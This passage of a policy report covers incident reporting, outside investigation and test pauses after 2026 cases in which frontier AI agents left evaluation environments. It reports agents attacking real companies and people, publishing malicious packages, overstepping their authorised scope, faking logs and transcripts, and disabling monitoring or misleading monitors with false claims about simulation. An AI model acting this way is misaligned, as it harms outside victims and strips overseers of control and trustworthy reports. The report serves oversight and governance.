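- Anthropic had been monitoring the run itself, and the agent had disguised its actions to get past that monitoring. The lab would still have had to judge whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- The maintainer had accepted the malicious code, and it had disabled medical equipment and injured a patient. The remaining question would be whether Anthropic had "lost control" of the model, a phrase SB 53 doesn't define.

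The answer is the same for the PyPI incident, which happened in one of Irregular's environments. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems. The damage would have had to average about $67 million per system to reach $1 billion, and Anthropic has reported no damage close to that.

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and those remarks later misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The remarks were a mistake if the model believed them, but they would look much more like a deceptive technique against its developer if it wrote them to reassure whoever might be checking. Anthropic has reported no evidence that it did, and the monitor wasn't running at the time, so the incident probably doesn't qualify as deception. But that depends on what the model meant by its own reasoning, which is a poor basis for a legal duty to report.

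If the incident had qualified, Anthropic's report to California would have been due on 8 August, 15 days after it identified the break-ins and nine days after it told the public. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims. On that evidence, the 72-hour deadline looks quite achievable, at least for a first report.

### Reports about the 2026 incidents

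No lab is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report about any of the 2026 cases, but the reports are confidential, so labs may have filed some. Cal OES runs a secure portal where labs and members of the public can file reports, and its first yearly summary may show how many it has reviewed.

The clearest official statement concerns an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during OpenAI's own test. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

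Snow's answer may be out of date. In July, Arnold and Llerena observed that the public record didn't show whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If any agent did this by deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, OpenAI had a stronger reason to file than in any of the Irregular cases.

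California apparently learned more by investigating OpenAI than it did through SB 53. Its attorney general opened a formal inquiry in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, and sued in November under the state's general law. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public.

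The subpoena had limits too. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Investigators also need a reason to open an inquiry. California had one because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, which SB 53 may not have required either company to do.

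*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The disagreement is over how far to lower the threshold for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Trivial reports could overwhelm a small office, but OpenAI would have filed fewer than two reports a week even if all 80 of its alleged incidents had fallen within a single year.

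Arnold and Llerena propose requiring labs to report an event if it is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. Labs could send a simple notice first and the details later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required labs to report some events that raised the risk of severe harm without causing any. Wiener may be right, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack raised that risk.

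In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger California law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Irregular cases that exposed private data, but it might not cover the AISI case, in which the maintainer rejected the code. The quoted passage does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

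A better rule would require labs to send a brief notice whenever a model under test gains unauthorised access to an outside party's systems. A lab could usually confirm the access within days, without determining what the model intended.

### What evaluators must do

The state laws place almost no duties on evaluators.

| Task | Who must do it under the state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | The lab |
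| Warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The lab |
| Publish a plan for handling critical safety incidents, and follow it | The lab, if it is large |
| Arrange an independent audit (Illinois) | The lab, if it is large |
| Produce and sign the audit report (Illinois) | The auditor, which could also be an evaluator |
| Tell the lab that its model left the authorised scope | Nobody |
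| Tell other labs about a fault in a shared environment | Nobody |
| Tell the affected party | Nobody |
| Report a break-in or near miss with no injury, no catastrophic damage and no deception of the lab | Nobody |

Contracts and general law may fill some of these gaps. But under SB 53 alone, an evaluator that discovered a reportable incident wouldn't have to tell anyone, and the lab's 15 days to report it wouldn't start until the lab discovered the incident itself.

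An evaluator can report voluntarily, as any member of the public can, but under terms like OpenAI's it may need the lab's permission first. SB 53's whistleblower protection probably doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff, such as an engineer at Irregular. It stops a lab from silencing or punishing "covered employees", those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and this seems to mean the lab's own staff.

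In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* on the commentary site AI Central, created the first state framework for independent AI auditing. The bills appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. In the versions debated in 2025, AB 1405 would have required certain AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, and SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to check and certify AI developers.

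A register with a complaints channel would give California something like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. A client or an employee could use it to report an auditor that concealed a fault in its own work. Firms like Irregular might not have to enrol, because they test how well a model can hack, whereas an audit usually checks whether a company is following rules. Neither idea would by itself require an evaluator to warn a lab or a victim.

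### The federal level

No federal statute specifically requires labs to report evaluation incidents. General cyber-incident law mostly places duties on the organisation that was attacked. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has no known legal power to compel a lab to report an incident.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on developing AI responsibly. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Press accounts of the accord mention no duty to report incidents. The auditor might discover a break-in that a company had not disclosed, but KPBS describes the accord as nonbinding, and a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

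An unusual provision of SB 53 could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A lab that chooses this route violates SB 53 if it fails to follow the federal standard. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October would be an obvious candidate, since they cover many more events than SB 53 does. But their timing standard, "as early as feasible", is hard to call equivalent to 15 days, so the agencies would probably have to add a firm deadline first. Cal OES isn't known to have designated anything.

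The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that seeks a uniform national policy. Government Technology reports that states that don't comply risk losing broadband funding that Congress has approved. But an executive order can't override a state statute. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. After the order, New York completed its law and Illinois passed one.

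SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a lab and a federal body. If a lab's testing agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract and forbids the lab to reveal what happened in a test, the lab could argue that it doesn't have to tell Cal OES about an incident in that test, even one in which somebody was hurt. The agreements' terms on incidents aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they create this conflict. CAISI could prevent it by adding a sentence to the agreements that permits any report a state law requires.

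Congress could replace these requirements with a single national reporting duty. In September, OpenAI called for federal requirements that would include incident reporting, and senators were negotiating a bill that would require frontier developers to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments, according to AI Central. Congress is not known to have passed it. If Congress overrides the state laws before it creates a federal reporting duty, a lab whose model injures someone during a test could have to report to the EU's AI Office but not under any American AI law.

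## Sharing evidence and bringing in independent investigators

A lab can satisfy California's reporting law with a few plain sentences giving its own account of what happened. To check that account, an outsider needs evidence from several organisations, and the lab holds most of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has taken on most of this work. It has published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and plans to review AISI's.

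### What investigators need, and who has it

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the runs | Whoever ran the test, and sometimes the lab too | What the model did, and in what order |
| The model's full reasoning | The lab | What the model wrote before each step |
| Network logs | The operator of the environment, and the affected party | Which outside systems the model really reached |
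| Configuration of the environment | The evaluator | Whether the boundary was open, and why |
| The model itself | The lab | Whether it would do the same again |
| Training data and records | The lab | Where the behaviour came from |
| Interviews with staff | Every organisation involved | Who knew what, and when |

Transcripts are a natural starting point, but they can be false. In the Hugging Face case, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The victim's network logs are a good check, because an agent can falsify its own transcript more easily than logs on a server it doesn't control.

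A transcript also can't show whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, or whether a particular part of its training taught it to behave that way. According to The Decoder, METR considers both questions essential, so it wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. An investigator with access to the model can restart it from a chosen point in the transcript, change one fact, and count how often it still attacks. This works only if the lab has kept that version of the model.

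Access to evidence can improve after an incident. In July AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, but its October study analysed the raw reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers and spoken answers from key employees. But employees who have signed confidentiality agreements can't say much unless the lab releases them from those agreements for the investigation.

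Security is one of several reasons for labs to limit what they share with outside investigators. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four levels of sensitivity. Hidden reasoning and access keys for models without their usual safeguards are at the third level. Information about internal incidents is at the highest, along with release dates and details of how a lab trains its models. Every extra copy could be stolen, and outsiders have already stolen an access key from METR. An incident file may also contain a working attack and the victim's name and data.

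Commercial secrecy is harder to handle because the same facts can matter to a rival and to someone assessing the risk. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this leads to disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

An investigator who works inside the lab, on the lab's machines, avoids some of these problems because no files have to leave the building. But the lab then decides how long the investigator can stay and which files are on the machines.

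### What METR has finished

| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, in Irregular's environments | AISI |
| Agreed access | Work on site at OpenAI | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information | Under discussion in August |
| Time | Six days | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree | Not announced |
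| Status | Published on 26 August | Agreement announced on 9 September, no findings published | No findings published |

METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the first data had gaps. That was a short time to study about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. METR took no payment for the work.

In July OpenAI said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking benchmark. METR later concluded in its report that they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Locking away the answers therefore wouldn't prevent a repeat by an agent that is trying to understand the scorer. OpenAI and Redwood Research published reports on the attack the same day as METR. Redwood had also worked with METR on the separate review of OpenAI's monitoring.

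METR's agreement with Anthropic is much more generous. Access to transcripts from outside the incident period is particularly useful because Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed.

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

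In August AISI was still working out the scope of its review with METR. The review matters because AISI designed the test that went wrong, but METR already works with AISI, so someone who distrusts AISI may not consider METR independent enough. A small organisation investigating two labs and a government institute could also notice causes that the incidents share, but the labs would have to let it use what it learned from one investigation in another.

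### Who can cut the report

METR's reviews of matters other than specific incidents show more clearly how much control labs keep over publication. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of its May study of four labs. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set out the terms of their October review for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes the November study.

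| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What the lab could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, with no other editorial control | METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Redact the public summary, and METR couldn't reveal the cuts | METR found flaws in the monitoring |
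| Review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | That report only | Veto or redact anything | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November | About 11 weeks of internal data, and interviews | Redact | Anthropic cut a lot |

A lab's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to what it will cut. In October Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but removed nothing, though the reviewers had seen only one document. METR had far more access in November, and there was far more that Anthropic would want to keep private.

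In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. Readers have to take part of METR's conclusions about risk on trust, because some of the findings that most informed them were redacted, according to a METR statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

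McCandlish's argument is weaker for incidents, because readers would learn little about how to train a better model from an account of how one got into a stranger's server. The argument still applies to the search for causes, which may identify specific training tasks, so a lab could reasonably publish the full sequence of events and redact some of the explanation.

METR also publishes findings unfavorable to labs. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from labs, although it accepts free use of their models.

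### How Anthropic changed its mind

On 30 July, six days after identifying its first three incidents, Anthropic wrote that they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets after mistaking them for part of a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic described the incidents as a security failure combined with two alignment problems, though several questions remained open. On 9 September, it settled on biased reasoning and recklessness as the explanation and said it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed.

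Between July and September, Anthropic had tested the July explanation by experiment:

- Staff replayed the PyPI run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to read the results as signs of a real system.
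- They asked the model about possible harm. It was more willing to admit it when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- They examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

The other two models had made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack the company. The internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most replays it did not stop, so its good behaviour in the July account may have been luck.

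Anthropic blames the July error on its wish to disclose quickly. Speed also contributed to the first search missing the January incident. But the facts that victims and other labs needed on 30 July, such as what the models had done and how they got online, have proved correct, and Anthropic had to withdraw only its explanation.

That error could have had practical consequences, because some partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. A partner who read in July that the trouble was mainly a badly configured test had less reason to watch the model closely than one who read the September account.

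A lab could reasonably wait before publishing an explanation of an incident, because people tend to remember the first explanation and may never see a correction. Victims may also act on details that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic warned that its July post reflected its current understanding and might change, but few readers give such a warning much weight.

Waiting for the complete analysis would have kept the incidents from the public for another 41 days. Other evaluators might have kept using environments with similar faults, and the press would probably have reported the incidents first, as it did with Meta and Google. It is better to announce early what happened, without yet committing to an explanation. AISI came closer to this in August, when it said it couldn't yet be certain when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

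Anthropic's correction is also more believable because it made the company's product look worse. It still comes from the company that built the model, but METR could check it against the same transcripts. Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript, so anyone can study that run.

### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari mistakenly calls them a joint review. Their independence is useful because AISI, which designed the test, and Anthropic, which trained the model, might each be tempted to blame the other's work.

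Anthropic and the UK AISI both studied Mythos 5's behaviour, and both criticised the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full version of AISI's study, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

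The two teams seem to disagree about whether a warning helps. Anthropic edited the model's notes to say that its actions could harm real people. When this warning came before the attack, the share of replays in which the model attacked fell from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). AISI edited a summary of the model's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall.

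The timing of the warnings might explain the difference. In Anthropic's replays, once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model became convinced that the plan was sound from reading its own progress notes. AISI's summary described what the model had already done, so the warnings in it may have come too late. If so, a warning in the instructions is useful, but somebody still needs to be able to stop the run.

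The disagreement about newer models is more serious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations differ over why those models behaved better in the simulations. One explanation is better training, which Anthropic had already suggested in September as a reason for the decline in biased reasoning. The other is that the newer models recognised that they were in a test, in which case the improvement might disappear on the real internet.

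Neither analysis can settle this with simulations alone, since a model that recognises tests will recognise a simulated one. Anthropic said in September that it was cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that everything is simulated. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 produced the same claim while it was attacking real people.

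Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, while AISI's researchers warn that a model can make monitoring harder by giving invalid justifications, as happened in the PyPI case. Both could be right, since Anthropic's newer monitors can block an action without relying on the model's explanation.

### Channels between the labs

The labs already have a standing channel for sharing some safety information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed. It covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

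Whether the agreement covers evaluation incidents depends on how its members read it. An open connection in a shared test environment could count as a vulnerability, and a model that attacks strangers might well show a capability of concern. But these categories seem designed to cover weaknesses in a lab's own models and attacks on those models by outsiders, rather than an evaluator's mistake. The agreement has no public deadline.

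All four labs in Irregular's cases were members, so Anthropic could have used the channel to warn the other three on 24 July. No lab has said that Anthropic did so, and OpenAI and Meta say they heard from Irregular.

Competitors' lawyers may be nervous about such exchanges because competition law can forbid rivals from sharing plans and release dates. A warning about a faulty environment doesn't need to include either. The Forum could make these warnings easier to share by stating that faults in shared test environments are covered and by agreeing on a short form for reporting them. Evaluators and institutes would also need a way to send and receive the form, which might fit the Forum's plans to share information beyond its members.

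Publication is slower but reaches everyone, including labs outside the Forum. Anthropic used details OpenAI published about the Hugging Face attack to build a simulation for its own models.

### What embedded evaluators would change

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies have since put this into practice very differently.

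Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. CNA reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, including those about incidents. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators start with less access. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

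These terms would make it hard for Anthropic to keep an incident quiet once METR knew about it. If Google had had such a team in July, the public might not have waited seven weeks to hear about the Gemini incident. It is less certain that METR would find an incident first, because Anthropic's own staff missed its incidents for months and an embedded team of six can't read everything either. The lab should therefore have to tell the team about any suspected incident the day it finds it.

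OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so investigating another break-in would probably require a new agreement.

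OpenAI describes this as a first phase. The four groups will learn things that no outsider could learn before, but this isn't what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why there were negotiations at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

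Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a lab's specific safety claims. This could work well for incidents. A lab might claim, for example, that none of its models gained unauthorised access to an outside system in the past six months. The evaluators would then look for a counterexample, and the lab would have to define what counts as such an incident.

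Such a claim would be hard to check for tests run outside the lab, because the lab may have no transcripts of them. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could confirm that the company's own records showed no incidents and still not know about a break-in at a testing firm. The embedded team could find such incidents only if outside testers let it search their records too.

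## Pausing, resuming and agreeing on a joint response

METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents was due to take eight weeks, but the people running a test have to decide much sooner what to stop, whom else to warn and when to go public. Either the lab or the evaluator can stop a test. Restarting it requires both, because the lab supplies the model and the evaluator runs the test.

### Who can decide alone

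| Decision | Who can take it alone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | The evaluator or the lab | A false alarm may delay the results |
| Stop every test in one environment | Whoever operates the environment | The same model may be running elsewhere |
| Stop all outside tests of a model | The lab, by cutting off access | The lab may not know what each tester is running |
| Warn other labs | A lab about its own model, an evaluator about its own fault | Confidentiality terms |
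| Publish | Each organisation, about its own conduct | The lab may have to approve an evaluator's text |
| Resume an outside test | Nobody | Either side can refuse |

On 28 July, AISI began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped its tests without waiting for either lab. It had not yet reviewed the other runs, so it could not have known how many had gone wrong.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for pausing its own research. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The two steps can take an hour, and Claude Opus 4.7 was downloading a real company's user data within half an hour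 of finding it, so the rule would have limited the damage but not prevented it. An evaluator could copy the rule into its contracts, but the monitoring it requires adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever OpenAI monitors, which a small firm might struggle to afford.

A pause also needs a clear scope. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and two days later AISI began testing Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic describes its external pause as covering pre-release models. Mythos 5 had probably gone to approved partners by then, which would explain why the pause didn't stop AISI. A pause on every outside test with reduced cyber safeguards, whatever the model's release status, would have covered AISI's test.

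Labs can withdraw a model from a tester for reasons unrelated to an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies in September to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither report connects the lost access with AISI's July incident. But an institute that has just lost access may hesitate to report its next mistake, so a lab that withdraws a model should tell the tester why.

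No regulator is publicly known to have ordered any of the summer's pauses in outside testing. European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

### How Anthropic, Irregular and AISI restarted

| | Anthropic | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Its cyber evaluations, then some higher-risk training | The affected evaluations | All related tests, then its highest-risk cyber tests |
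| When | 23 July | After Anthropic's warning on 27 July | 28 July |
| Conditions for restarting | New monitoring and isolation, and commitments from outside testers | A new containment process before it restores internet access | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a rethink of test design |
| Who set them | Anthropic | Irregular | AISI |
| Restart | External tests by 31 August | Unclear | Most work, announced on 1 October |

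Anthropic's external pause lasted at most 39 days, and AISI's lasted about nine weeks. AISI probably needed longer because it had opened the internet connection on purpose and so had to reconsider how it designed its tests, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had a mistake to correct.

AISI continued some of its work during the pause. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and some of that testing probably happened then. In late September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations let AISI study the behaviour that had caused its own incident without putting another software project at risk.

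The three organisations agreed very few of the conditions jointly. Anthropic wrote its own practices for outside testers, and decides only requests for internet access together with the evaluator. AISI chose its own three conditions in August and declared in October that it had met them. Irregular told OpenAI that the faults were no longer active and that it had added safeguards. OpenAI's announcement repeats that assurance but doesn't mention whether OpenAI checked it. The clearest joint action was the clean-up by AISI and GitHub, which CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* also reports.

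An organisation that sets its own conditions can act quickly and usually knows its own faults best, but it also decides when it has done enough. John Strand, who owns a security firm, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that frontier AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. This summer's events partly support his view, since Irregular and Anthropic had both wrongly believed that the test environments were sealed.

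Separate conditions also make testing harder for an evaluator with several clients. Anthropic wants tests to run without internet access by default. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, according to CyberScoop. If another lab wanted its model tested online, Irregular would have to keep separate environments for the two clients and make sure nobody confused them. A common minimum standard would reduce the risk of confusion.

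Restarting work in stages seems better than restarting everything at once. OpenAI assessed each workload before letting it resume, and prioritized safety research when moving work to more secure systems. Anthropic took a similar approach in April, before the incidents came to light, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each one it fixed had to pass a new review before being used again. After the July incidents, Anthropic resumed most of its paused training while some high-risk environments waited for a manual review.

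In their October practices, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to check that monitors, logs, lists of permitted sites and shutdown mechanisms work before agents run again, according to The Vanguard USA. A shutdown check might have caught the fault that stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from ending its own run in January. The agencies also say senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, which makes somebody accountable but leaves the decision inside the organisation. They separately recommend having outside evaluators assess the controls.

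Pausing outside tests leaves less time for them if the lab keeps to its release date. Anthropic announced on 31 August that external cyber testing had resumed, and it launched Mythos 5.1 the next day. Anthropic didn't say in its post when in August the tests restarted, so it is unclear how long outside cyber testers had with the new model. A lab that suspends outside testing for safety reasons should either delay the release to make up the lost time or say which tests it cut short.

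### What followed OpenAI's promise

The review that OpenAI promised on 4 August was to cover notification and escalation, as well as how the company identifies higher-risk tests, handles requests for internet access, and sets rules for credentials and for stopping a run.

It is unclear what the review changed, or whether the promised meeting with institutes, evaluators and other labs took place. A few days after the promise, OpenAI said it would share recommendations with its testing partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI has also pledged to build voluntary standards with other frontier labs, "with or without government support". These standards could include incident reporting, but the pledge is much broader and doesn't mention it.

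OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents that covers triage, response and external reporting. If OpenAI defines "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California's law does, this section can't serve as the promised process for outside tests.

Recommendations from OpenAI to its testers would help with warnings in only one direction. Evaluators need to know whom to call at OpenAI, which learned about the July incidents from AISI and Irregular. But OpenAI also needs to know whom to call at each evaluator, because the next warning could come from the lab, as Anthropic's did.

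The October practices come closest to a shared protocol. ExecutiveGov reports that they build on a workshop NIST held in May, before the summer's announcements, and on feedback from members of NIST's industry consortium. According to National Law Review, they include scoring the severity of incidents, holding drills and setting up a channel for incoming reports. An evaluator would still have to turn them into a list of names and phone numbers, and they bind a lab only if it accepts them in a contract.

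Other shared efforts were still plans in the autumn, including AISI's technical practices, the Frontier Model Forum's wider information sharing, and Irregular's white paper, which OpenAI said it would contribute to.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes how AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for AI security incidents. The finished playbook has a checklist of information to share voluntarily, from first detection to technical analysis, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. Labs and evaluators could test their joint response protocol in a similar exercise before they need it. This could take an afternoon, ideally on a Saturday to check whether contacts can be reached at the weekend.

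### What software disclosure offers, and where it fails

Software companies already have a routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for handling dangerous information that affects several competitors. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a fix, and both publish on an agreed date, so that users can protect themselves when attackers learn of the flaw. Researchers usually set a deadline to prevent stalling. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

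When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator tells them all and asks them to keep it secret until a common date. That secrecy is hard to maintain. In mid-2017, Google researchers told chipmakers about the processor flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown. Chipmakers, operating-system developers and large cloud companies secretly prepared fixes for release on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed the software changes. Some smaller cloud companies got no advance warning.

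A faulty test environment shared by several labs is a similar problem. The evaluator can coordinate the response because it can fix the environment for everyone and has a list of its clients. Ordinary software flaws that a model discovers, such as the one in Artifactory, can go through the existing process unchanged. In 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how vulnerability disclosure might apply to weaknesses in AI safeguards.

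The comparison fails on the need for secrecy. A software maker may need weeks to write a fix, while an evaluator can shut down a faulty environment in minutes. Once the environment is shut down, secrecy mainly protects the reputations of the evaluator and the labs, unless the affected company still has a weakness that others could exploit.

Affected people also cannot wait until an agreed date to be told. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that an agent in AISI's test sent files to real people through a file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The recipients needed to be told immediately not to open the files.

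A model's behaviour cannot be fixed quickly. If Anthropic had treated Mythos 5's willingness to attack real systems as a software vulnerability and kept it secret for 90 days, other testers would have gone on using the model without knowing about it. The coordinator in software disclosure is also usually a neutral party, whereas an evaluator like Irregular would be coordinating the disclosure of its own mistake.

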